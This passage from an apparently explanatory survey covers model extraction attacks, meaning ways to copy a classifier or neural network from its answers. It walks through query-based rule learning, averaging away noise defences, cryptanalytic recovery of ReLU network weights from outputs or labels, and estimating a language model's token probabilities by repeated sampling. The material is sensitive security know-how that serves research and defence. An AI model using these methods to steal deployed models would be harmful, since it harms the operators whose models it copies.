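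The chance of ever accepting a rule that disagrees with the target on at least a fraction ε of inputs is then below δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The guarantee of fidelity applies only to inputs from the test distribution, and the tests would almost certainly miss behavior triggered only by a password.

### Extracting readable rules from neural networks

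Researchers have also used these ideas to explain neural networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a method that imitates a network with a decision tree that people can read to understand the network's decisions.

An ordinary tree-building program divides its training examples at each test, so it has few left for choosing the tests near the bottom. TREPAN can generate more inputs that would reach the same point in the tree and query the network for their labels. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. It always extended the tree at the point with the greatest potential to improve fidelity to the network, and stopped at 15 tests at most.

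The table compares the networks with TREPAN's trees and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the training data. All figures are for examples not used in training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
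| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicting party from congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, learning from the network's answers produced a more accurate tree than learning from the data alone, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The networks were small by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units, but a tree with 15 tests could still only approximate them. TREPAN also used the network's training data, both as examples and to generate realistic inputs. Someone outside the company would usually have to find a substitute for that data.

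L* requires a target that behaves like an automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used L* to find out what recurrent networks had learned. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each. The network's outputs answered the membership queries. For equivalence queries, the method grouped the network's internal states into a rough automaton and compared it with the one L* had proposed. When the two gave different answers for a string, the method ran the string through the network to see which was right.

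This works well when the network has learned a simple rule. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, the method recovered the exact automaton the network had been trained to imitate, with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.

Inspecting internal states requires white-box access, so the method is not a query-only attack. But Weiss and colleagues also tested a version that looked for counterexamples by random sampling, which an outside user could do. They trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced brackets and gave each version 400 seconds per network. The automata extracted using internal states handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Those extracted using random sampling handled a depth of only two for one network and three for the other, and agreed with them on 87% and 94% of the strings. Random strings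 rarely contain deeply nested brackets, so the sampling version seldom found counterexamples.

Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on its 40,000 training strings or on 2,000 test strings, yet the white-box version quickly found errors in the network, such as accepting "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found none in the same time. But the white-box version failed to extract a useful automaton. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

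All these networks gave repeatable answers. The email network was hard to copy as an automaton because its actual rule was much more complicated than the one its designers intended. Determinism removes noise from the answers, but the number of answers an attacker needs depends largely on the structure of the rule. Deep networks have a different structure, made up of many linear pieces, so copying them requires other methods.

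### Benefits for the operator

An operator also has good reasons to want a repeatable system. A lender, for example, can give two applicants with identical details the same decision, and if one of them complains, it can reproduce the decision by rerunning the application on the same version of the model. An auditor who finds a mistake can give the operator the input that causes it, and the operator can rerun that input to check a correction. If answers varied at random, one run would not be enough to show that a fault existed or had been fixed.

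Because the answers are repeatable, a customer also learns nothing new about the current rule by sending the same input again. If the answers had independent noise, the customer could average them to reduce it. The operator can store earlier answers and return them for repeated inputs without running the model. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries must send 10,000 different inputs to benefit from all of them.

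The same reliability also helps attackers. An auditor can find the lender's income threshold in 17 queries, and so can anyone else who can submit that many applications. The operator could change the rule regularly while keeping each version repeatable, and store old versions so that auditors can still reproduce past decisions. This gives a simple threshold little protection, because an attacker can track each small change with ten queries. It would better protect a model that takes 100,000 queries to copy, if the changes were large enough to make the attacker start again.

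## Does randomness in the answers protect the system?

These attacks rely on repeatable answers, which an operator could prevent by giving some wrong answers at random. Suppose the lender with a secret income threshold between $1 and $100,000 reverses each decision with probability 10%. An attacker could find the threshold in 17 queries if every answer were correct, but a single wrong answer makes the halving search end at the wrong threshold. An attacker who asks each question once gets 17 correct answers only about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷).

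### Asking again

If the lender makes a fresh random choice for every query, the attacker can send each application several times and believe the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives the number of repeats. If each answer is wrong with probability p, below one half, then for r repeats

Pr[at least half the answers are wrong] ≤ e^(−2r(1/2 − p)²)

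With p = 0.1, the right-hand side is e^(−0.32r). The search takes 17 votes, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 17e^(−0.32r). For 99% success, this bound must be no more than 0.01, which requires r to be at least ln(1,700)/0.32, or 23.2. The attacker therefore needs 24 repeats per step and 408 queries in total.

This figure is cautious. Computing the probabilities exactly, instead of bounding them, shows that 11 repeats per step are enough, for a total of 187 queries. An attacker can use even fewer by repeating some questions less often than others. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) describes a search that keeps checking whether the target is still inside the current range, and goes back a step if a check fails, because an earlier answer was probably wrong. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound that depends on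 how much information each noisy answer carries. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, so finding this threshold takes at least roughly 31 queries on average.

More noise raises the cost, but slowly at first. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality and the same 99% target.

| Decisions reversed | Repeats per step | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 408 |
| 30% | 93 | 1,581 |
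| 40% | 372 | 6,324 |
| 45% | 1,488 | 25,296 |

At 50%, the answers would tell an attacker nothing, but they would be equally useless to everyone else.

The same reasoning applies well beyond thresholds. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that if a two-class system gives the right label more than half the time on every input, majority voting can adapt any noise-free attack that chooses its own queries. If the original attack takes q queries, the adapted one takes q ln(q)/(1 − 2p)², up to a constant factor, where p is the highest error rate on any input. With many classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

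The paper also tested this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. Without noise, the attack took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price. When the system reversed 40% of its labels, an attack designed for noisy answers needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to reach the same precision. The attacker knew the error rate in advance, and the two figures come from different algorithms, so the fortyfold increase isn't due to noise alone.

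Noise in confidence scores is just as easy to average away. Averaging n independent answers divides the typical error by √n, so 100 repeats reduce an error of 0.05 to 0.005, about the largest error that rounding to two decimals can cause. Repeating each query 100 times would raise the average for the logistic regressions from 41 queries to 4,100.

### Noise that never changes

The lender can make repeated queries useless by computing each random choice from the application and a secret key, so that the same income always gets the same decision, right or wrong. Twenty-four repeats would then return the same answer 24 times. This makes the system deterministic in the sense used earlier, but its rule is now the threshold plus about 10,000 scattered exceptions.

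The attacker can still ask about neighbouring incomes. The correct answer for $50,001 is the same as for $50,000 unless the threshold lies between them, but the lender decides separately whether to reverse each answer. The attacker can therefore ask about 24 nearby incomes instead of repeating one query 24 times, and take the majority answer. Ten such steps take 240 queries and leave a range of about 98 possible thresholds. The attacker then asks once about every income in that range and about two dozen on either side, in case a vote near the edge was wrong. Finally, the attacker picks the threshold that contradicts the fewest answers. The whole search takes fewer than 400 queries. It finds the exact threshold about 70% of the time and otherwise usually misses by a few dollars.

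Those few dollars of uncertainty about the threshold do protect the system, because no further query can remove it. The scattered exceptions are also protected, since the attacker can discover each one only by asking about that income. A copy with the right threshold would therefore agree with the lender on only about 90% of incomes. This is mostly a problem for an attacker who wants fidelity, meaning a copy that reproduces the service's actual answers. The copy still follows the lender's intended policy better than the service does, because the service gets one decision in ten wrong.

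Querying nearby inputs helps the attacker only when those inputs usually have the same correct answer and the noise affects each one separately. If the lender reversed its decisions for whole blocks of incomes, the attacker would need to query incomes further away, but every honest applicant in a reversed block would get the wrong decision.

With either kind of noise, about 100 out of 1,000 honest applicants get the wrong decision. If the noise is independent, they can apply again, though this takes more queries. If the noise is fixed, applying again gives the same answer, and two people whose incomes differ by a dollar may get opposite answers for no reason the lender could defend.

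*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) measured a similar trade-off for an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers that customers use to train their own classifiers. Adding random noise to those numbers made honest customers' classifiers less accurate. Classifiers built on a stolen copy of the encoder were only around 10% less accurate than these, and the paper concludes that a useful defence needs a wider gap in accuracy between honest customers' classifiers and those built on a stolen copy.

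### Random classifiers

An operator can hurt honest users less by concentrating the randomness near the decision boundary. *Exploring Connections* describes and attacks a linear classifier that does this, designed by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Training produces a probability distribution over weight vectors, all of which classify the data accurately. For every query, the system draws a new vector and uses it to choose the label. Nearly all the vectors agree on inputs far from the boundary, but for inputs close to it the two labels are almost equally likely.

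An efficient attack makes most of its queries near the boundary, where the answers are noisy. In the designers' experiments on 15 data sets, the attacker's estimate of the weights typically had ten times the error it had against a fixed classifier. Adding independent noise to a fixed classifier gave less protection.

*Exploring Connections* confirms that this randomness stops the efficient attacks. For each input that one of these attacks generated, the researchers drew 1,000 weight vectors and found that, on average, close to half gave a different label from the central classifier. On some inputs the wrong label was more common, so an attacker who repeated the query and took the majority label would get the wrong answer. The attacker can't tell which inputs those are.

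A cruder attack still works. The attacker picks inputs at random from all directions, queries each one once, adds up the inputs labelled positive and subtracts those labelled negative. The inputs tend to cancel out in directions along the boundary, leaving a vector that points in the direction of the classifier's weights. Most random inputs are far enough from the boundary to get a reliable label, and the errors near it largely cancel too. Making the noise permanent would stop voting but not this attack, which never needs to repeat an input.

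The crude attack found the direction to within about 0.1 using at most 10,000 queries, which cost no more than $1 at Amazon's price. With that error, the copy and the original disagree on about 3% of inputs drawn evenly from all directions. Getting within about 0.001 took around ten million queries, or $1,000, whereas the efficient attack on a fixed classifier had reached 0.0001 with 900 queries. In theory, each additional decimal digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many queries for the crude attack, but only a constant number more for the efficient one. Randomness near the boundary therefore makes a precise copy much harder to extract but does little to prevent a rough one.

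An evader may need only a rough copy of the model. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, objects that the designers measured how far the attacker's weights were from the true ones but never showed that the attacker had failed to learn a good classifier. Because the system has to remain accurate, most of the labels it gives an attacker are correct. On some data sets, the success rate of later evasion attempts fell only from 80% to 65%.

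Differential privacy also adds calibrated randomness, but it protects individual training records. A system can keep those records private while revealing its decision rule.

### Sampling in language models

Language models are usually designed to draw each token at random according to its probability. Many interfaces let the user set a temperature τ, which divides the logits before the softmax. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and lower ones favour the most probable token.

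Take three tokens with the logits from the mail filter: 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.2% | 12.2% |

At temperature zero, the system always takes the token with the highest logit.

Each randomly drawn token is evidence about the model's output probabilities, unlike the lender's noise, which hid a correct answer. An attacker who receives only text can estimate these probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often each token comes next. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes this method for services that return no log-probabilities. For the token with a probability of 26%, the typical error of the estimate is 4.4 percentage points after 100 draws and 0.44 after 10,000. At temperature zero, the attacker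 would learn only which token is most probable.

Precise estimates can require many queries. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) considered it too expensive to obtain a model's probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100, which would have taken thousands of requests. But a rough ranking is enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one developer's model derives from another's, using the probabilities that a model gives to known continuations of a text. Its estimates of these probabilities from generated text alone had a correlation with the actual values of 0.71 with one draw per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16.

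Sampling helps the attacker even more if the interface returns the log-probability of each chosen token. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt would show the same token and the same number again. With sampling, each new token comes with its log-probability, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate it by counting. A higher temperature brings up rare tokens sooner. In the example, the third token takes about 28 draws to appear on average at temperature 1 and about eight at temperature 2. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature 2 for this reason, although its attack on models with billions of weights takes more than 200 billion tokens.

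### Why temperature zero isn't fully repeatable

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of this variation to how servers share their processors between users.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

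A language model performs an enormous number of such additions on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. To use them fully, a server handles requests from several users as one batch. The software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch size, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the results. The batch size depends on how many requests are waiting, which no single user can see or control. The company points out that a typical server gives identical results if it receives exactly the same batch, which contradicts the common explanation that the results vary because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

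These differences matter when two tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

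When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds this way instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later project, LLM-42, that enforces repeatability only for requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need it. Some services let users fix a seed, the starting value for the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes only the sampling repeatable and does not remove the differences caused by batching.

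These differences offer little protection. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times while varying the other requests processed alongside them, on four models of 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of GPU. They tracked the ten likeliest tokens at each step. The probability varied by less than 0.01% across all runs for about 90% of these tokens, and by 5% or more for only about 1%. The logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax dampens the effect of such shifts when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Larger changes occurred mainly for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens were competing.

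An attacker who wants a rough copy can ignore variation this small. It matters more to an attack that needs many exact digits, although repeating a query at different times may average some of it out. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also use the variation to infer the provider's hardware, batch size or load, but they didn't test this.

### Randomness in the attacker's own training

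A copy can also differ from its target because of chance in the attacker's training. A neural network starts training from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, a small group at a time. Each group changes the weights slightly, and every later change depends on the earlier ones, so even a difference in a number's last digit can grow into larger differences in the weights and the answers.

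Jagielski and colleagues used the clothing pictures to measure how much this matters. They controlled which random choices the copies shared with the target and repeated each run ten times. In the most favourable case, a copy had the same starting weights and the same order of examples as the target, so GPU nondeterminism was the only remaining source of randomness.

| Inputs | Agreement with no shared randomness | Agreement with only GPU nondeterminism left |
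|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered to mislead the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random values | 60.2% | 65.7% |

On ordinary pictures, GPU nondeterminism alone could produce almost all the disagreement between copies. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training data could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity on these pictures. This figure is not a general limit, because it comes from one small data set on which the models were about 90% accurate. The copies agreed most reliably on typical examples of each class.

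Repeating queries would not have helped the attacker in this experiment, because the target's answers contained no noise to average away. The uncertainty came from training the copy, which can produce many different networks from the same answers. Attackers can make their own training repeatable, but the result will match the target only if they also reproduce the random choices and rounding in the target's original training run, which the answers don't contain. This limits fidelity far more than task accuracy, and it applies only to copies made by training. An attacker who solves for the weights directly, as with logistic regression, doesn't depend on a random starting point.

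## Can the weights of a deep network be recovered from its answers?

Solving for the weights directly avoids the randomness of training a copy, but the equations used for logistic regression don't work for a network with a hidden layer. A ReLU network allows a different method because its output consists of linear pieces, and the places where two pieces meet reveal the hidden units (neurons) one at a time.

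### Corners in the output

A neuron's total is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron is active when this total is positive, and inactive when ReLU gives zero. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the whole network acts as a single linear formula. When one switches, the formula changes, and the output changes slope but doesn't jump. An input at which a neuron's total is exactly zero is called a critical point.

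Take a network with one input and two neurons, A and B:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(4 − x) + 5

Neuron A is active when x is above 1, and neuron B when x is below 4.

| Range of x | Active neurons | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | B | 13 − 2x | −2 |
| 1 to 4 | A and B | 7 + 4x | 4 |
| Above 4 | A | 6x − 1 | 6 |

Suppose an attacker receives exact outputs and knows that there are two neurons, but doesn't know their weights. Queries at 0 and 0.1 return 13 and 12.8, which gives the line 13 − 2x. Queries at 5 and 5.1 return 29 and 29.6, which gives 6x − 1. If there were only one corner between 0 and 5, it would be where these lines meet, at x = 1.75 with an output of 9.5, but a query there returns 14. The attacker therefore splits the range and tries again. The line around 2.5 is 7 + 4x, which meets 13 − 2x at x = 1, where both equal 11. A query at 1 returns 11, so this is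 a corner. The same method finds the other corner at x = 4.

The slope rises by 6 at the first corner and by 2 at the second. For a neuron with input weight a and output weight c, the rise is |a| × c, whether the neuron turns on or off there. The attacker can't separate the two factors, so they set the size of each input weight to 1 and use 6 and 2 as the output weights. Neuron A is then either ReLU(x − 1) or ReLU(1 − x), and neuron B is either ReLU(x − 4) or ReLU(4 − x).

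A neuron with several inputs has a weight for each, and in the first layer its critical points form a flat surface (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). From a critical point, the attacker takes small steps forwards and backwards along each input and measures the change in slope. If the neuron's weights are 3 and −1, the changes are in the ratio 3 to 1. To compare their signs, the attacker steps along both inputs together, which gives a change of 2 on the same scale. If the signs were the same, the change would be 4. The attacker now knows all the weights up to a common factor, which may be positive or negative.

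### Signs, layers and symmetries

The sign of that factor determines on which side of the critical point the neuron is active. In the example there are four combinations, and they predict slopes of −2, 0, −8 and −6 to the left of both corners. Only −2 matches the answers, so A is active on the right and B on the left. Any one answer then gives the constant, and the copy is

6·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(4 − x) + 5

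Neuron A's weights differ from the original's, but the next layer cancels the change of scale, so the answers are the same for every x. Besides rescaling and reordering neurons, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists two changes that no query can detect: merging two neurons with identical weights, and dropping a neuron whose output the next layer ignores. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a negative number does change the answers, because it makes the neuron active on the wrong side of its boundary. The attacker therefore has to find each neuron's sign, though not its scale.

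In a deeper network, the attacker uses the recovered first layer to compute its output for any query, then treats the remaining layers as a smaller network whose input is that output. Researchers call this peeling off a layer. The critical surface of a second-layer neuron bends in the input space wherever a first-layer neuron switches, but it is flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the same method applies.

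The attacker has less control over the second layer's inputs, however. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so many combinations of these inputs are impossible. If a first-layer neuron is inactive at a critical point, it outputs zero, and the attacker can learn nothing from that point about the weight connecting it to the second layer. The attacker then needs other critical points where the neuron is active.

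The freedom to choose queries is essential. If an attacker has only a fixed list of inputs and answers, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits them is NP-hard, a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite.

### Attacks that use exact outputs

Jagielski and colleagues developed the first practical attack of this kind that needed only inputs and outputs. It worked on networks with one hidden layer. Earlier methods had needed either the slopes themselves or measurements of the processor's power use.

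*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extends the approach to deeper networks. It compares a network to a block cipher, which encrypts data by alternating secret steps with publicly known non-linear ones. Cryptographers judge a cipher partly by whether someone who can encrypt chosen messages can work out the key. They took decades to design ciphers that withstand this attack, and networks aren't designed to withstand it. Networks are also easier to attack because a small change to the input usually changes the output in proportion, whereas a good cipher's output is scrambled by any small change to the message.

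The table compares the 2020 attack with the best earlier one. The error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the target's on inputs between 0 and 1.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Earlier attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 neurons | 25,120 | 300,000 queries, error 23 | 600,000 queries, error 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 128 neurons | 100,480 | 1.2 million queries, error 34 | 3.0 million queries, error 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
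| 10 and 10 | 210 | 4.2 million queries, error 0.09 | 66,000 queries, error 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 and 20 | 620 | 34 million queries, failed | 140,000 queries, error 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 and 20 | 4,020 | none | 370,000 queries, error 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20, 10 and 10 | 1,110 | none | 230,000 queries, error 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The earlier attack in the first two rows is by Jagielski and colleagues. It needed fewer queries, but its copies could give very different outputs from the original network on some inputs. The earlier attack in the next two rows is by Rolnick and Körding. Extracting the 128-neuron network, which recognised handwritten digits, took less than an hour.

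All the deeper networks in the table are tiny, because the attack generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer. Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with the "neuron wiggle". Starting at a neuron's critical point, the attacker changes the input slightly in a direction that affects this neuron's total much more than the others'. The change passes through the neuron to the output only on its active side, because ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. The attacker moves in both directions to see which has the larger effect.

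The comparison can give the wrong answer. At x = 4 in the example, neuron B is active on the left, but the output changes by 6 per unit to the right and only 4 per unit to the left. The larger change comes from neuron A, and because the example has only one input, the attacker cannot change B's value without also changing A's. Neurons are much easier to separate in a network with thousands of inputs, where taking the majority result from about 200 points was enough to correct the remaining errors. The first and last hidden layers allowed quicker methods based on linear equations.

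The test network classified small colour pictures and had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores. The demonstration recovered only the signs. To recover the weights up to scale, the attack relied on the techniques from 2020, and *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that nobody had made those work beyond three layers. It attributes the failures to critical points that left some weights undetermined and to a growing number of points from deeper layers that the attacker mistook for points from the layer under attack. The paper fixes both problems and presents a complete attack on deeper networks for attackers who receive logits.

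### Labels alone

Most users never see a model's logits. An attacker who receives only labels can't measure a slope or tell when a query has crossed a critical point, and can find only the decision boundary.

That boundary carries the same information. Suppose a classifier has a second input, y, and answers "yes" when y is greater than f(x), where f is the function from the example. Its boundary is the graph of f, with corners at x = 1 and x = 4. For any x, the attacker can find the boundary's height by repeatedly halving a range of y, and can then locate the corners as before. In general, the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches on or off.

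Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, turned this into an attack, which they presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and search between them for a point on the boundary.
2. Measure which way the boundary faces there by finding where it lies along each input, then walk along it until it bends, and measure its direction again on the other side.
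3. Collect many bends and work out which ones belong to the same neuron. Together they determine the neuron's critical surface, and so its weights up to scale and sign.
4. Find the sign by walking along the boundary in both directions from a bend. Neurons in later layers tend to switch sooner on the active side. Take a majority vote over many bends, then go on to the next layer.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report extracting an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Only one earlier attack had recovered weights of deep ReLU networks from labels. It tried every combination of signs, and its largest targets had four neurons.

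Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the sign-recovery test on the trained network used white-box access. The software calculated the boundary's direction from the true weights and read the neurons' states directly. A real attacker has to estimate both from labels, and may mistake an estimation error for a bend in the boundary. The experiment therefore supports the geometry behind the attack but doesn't show what a black-box attack on that network would require.

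A later version of the 2024 paper adds a demonstration that uses only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers constructed this network, rather than training it, so that the weight vectors in each layer were at right angles to one another and each neuron was active on about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues explain that this design makes the signs much easier to find.

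### The dispute over polynomial time

An attack takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The 2023 and 2024 papers both claim polynomial time in their titles, and the claim applies to ordinary networks. No attack can run in polynomial time on every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with only 30 hidden neurons output zero everywhere except on a tiny part of the input space, which poses the same problem as the system that accepts one secret string. With 256 possible values for each input, finding that part can take about 256¹⁰ queries, or roughly 10²⁴, even with logits.

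Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can miss a neuron that plays no part in shaping the boundary, but consider this unlikely in normally trained networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that a related problem becomes typical as networks get deeper. To find a neuron's critical surface, the attacker has to observe the neuron switching between active and inactive. If it is inactive on only one input in a million, only about two in a million random pairs of inputs will put it in different states.

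Researchers trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer to recognise digits and clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was least often active and the one that was least often inactive. These lowest frequencies fell exponentially with depth. In a separate search that collected a million bends, the number of bends belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to its chance of switching between active and inactive. The number of queries needed to find every neuron would therefore grow exponentially with depth.

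Leaving a neuron out of the copy rarely changes the output if that neuron is almost never active, but one that is almost always active feeds into every later calculation. When the researchers left one of these always-active neurons out of the ninth layer, their estimates of the tenth layer's weights were slightly wrong, and collecting more bends eventually stopped helping. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

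Their own remedy takes much of the force out of this objection. A neuron that is always active never uses the non-linear part of ReLU, so an attacker can treat it as a linear term and recover its effect from the next layer. Suppose the attacker in the example only ever tries values of x below 4. Neuron B is then always active and contributes 8 − 2x, and the copy becomes

6·ReLU(x − 1) + 13 − 2x

This is exactly right up to x = 4, but at x = 5 it gives 27 instead of 29. More generally, if a copy treats n neurons as always active or always inactive, and each behaves otherwise on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy is wrong on at most a share nε of them. With ten such neurons and ε of one in a billion, that is at most one input in 100 million. The guarantee applies to inputs like the random noise the attacker sampled. Ordinary pictures might make the same neurons switch more often.

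The evidence on both sides is mostly compatible. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active neurons in their trained networks, but those networks had eight hidden layers, not 19. Ito and colleagues measured a trend and did not prove that every deep network follows it. If the trend holds, recovering every neuron from labels isn't polynomial in depth, though making a copy that is almost always right may still be. Ito and colleagues tested the remedy on simulated bends without measurement errors and left open whether it would work with realistic noise.

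### A complete attack on small networks

In the September 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues ran the whole attack using only labels, on networks they had trained in the usual way. They replaced the walk along the boundary with a method for finding signs that needs no further queries. A neuron's own weights help determine which way the boundary faces only on the active side of a bend, so over many bends the angle between the boundary's direction and those weights varies more on that side. In a white-box comparison on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron. The older method found 337, although its designers recommend 100 to 1,000 bends.

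The researchers also had to rule out false neurons, because bends from a later layer, or from one long flat stretch of boundary, can appear to come from a single neuron in the current layer. They checked each candidate by predicting where else the boundary should bend if the neuron were real.

The four target networks each had 784 inputs, ten classes, 16 neurons per hidden layer and about 14,000 parameters. The times in the table are for recovering the weights up to sign.

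| Pictures | Hidden layers | Queries | Time | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs, with errors in the weights below 0.00001. This is strong evidence that labels alone can reveal the weights of a trained network several layers deep.

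The agreement figures are harder to interpret because they come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. The attack also needs a very large number of queries. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, since the attacker has to locate the boundary along all 784 input dimensions on both sides. The attack collected 20,000 bends for the smaller networks and 400,000 for the larger ones. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost about $2.7 million for a network with four hidden layers and $53 million for one with six. The 2020 attack, which used exact outputs, copied a network with seven times as many parameters but only one hidden layer for the equivalent of $1,500.

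### Distance from deployed models

A language model with a billion parameters has about 70,000 times as many as the networks in the 2026 demonstration. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports black-box experiments with labels on other small networks, including a version of LeNet-5, an early design for recognising digits. It reports only partial black-box experiments on a network with 3,072 inputs.

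Architecture may be a bigger obstacle than size. These attacks mostly target fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their attack to work on convolutional networks, which are a special case of fully connected ones, but they exclude connections that skip layers. Their method also needs activation functions with sharp corners, so it can't handle smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Many language models use smooth functions and also multiply input-dependent values together, so their output doesn't consist of linear pieces. The last layer of a language model is an exception because it is purely linear.

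The attacks also need very precise arithmetic. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume the target calculates with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Operators often run large models with 16 bits or fewer. Suppose the example network rounded its outputs to three digits. Inputs of 0 and 0.01 would both return 13.0, and the slope would appear to be zero. An attacker could take a larger step, from 0 to 0.5, because this network's corners are far apart, but in a network with thousands of neurons, a step that large might cross many corners. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, because the attacker uses each recovered layer to find the next.

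The attacker must also be able to submit any real numbers as inputs. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker who must upload an image can't change a pixel by a millionth. A user of a language model can only choose tokens, so they can't submit an input halfway between two tokens.

Finally, most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, begin to address this limitation, including for convolutional networks.

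## What do token probabilities reveal about a language model's design?

The last layer of a language model is linear, so an attacker can study it without the corner-finding methods that work on small ReLU networks. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a hidden vector of d numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which holds d weights for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one logit per token.

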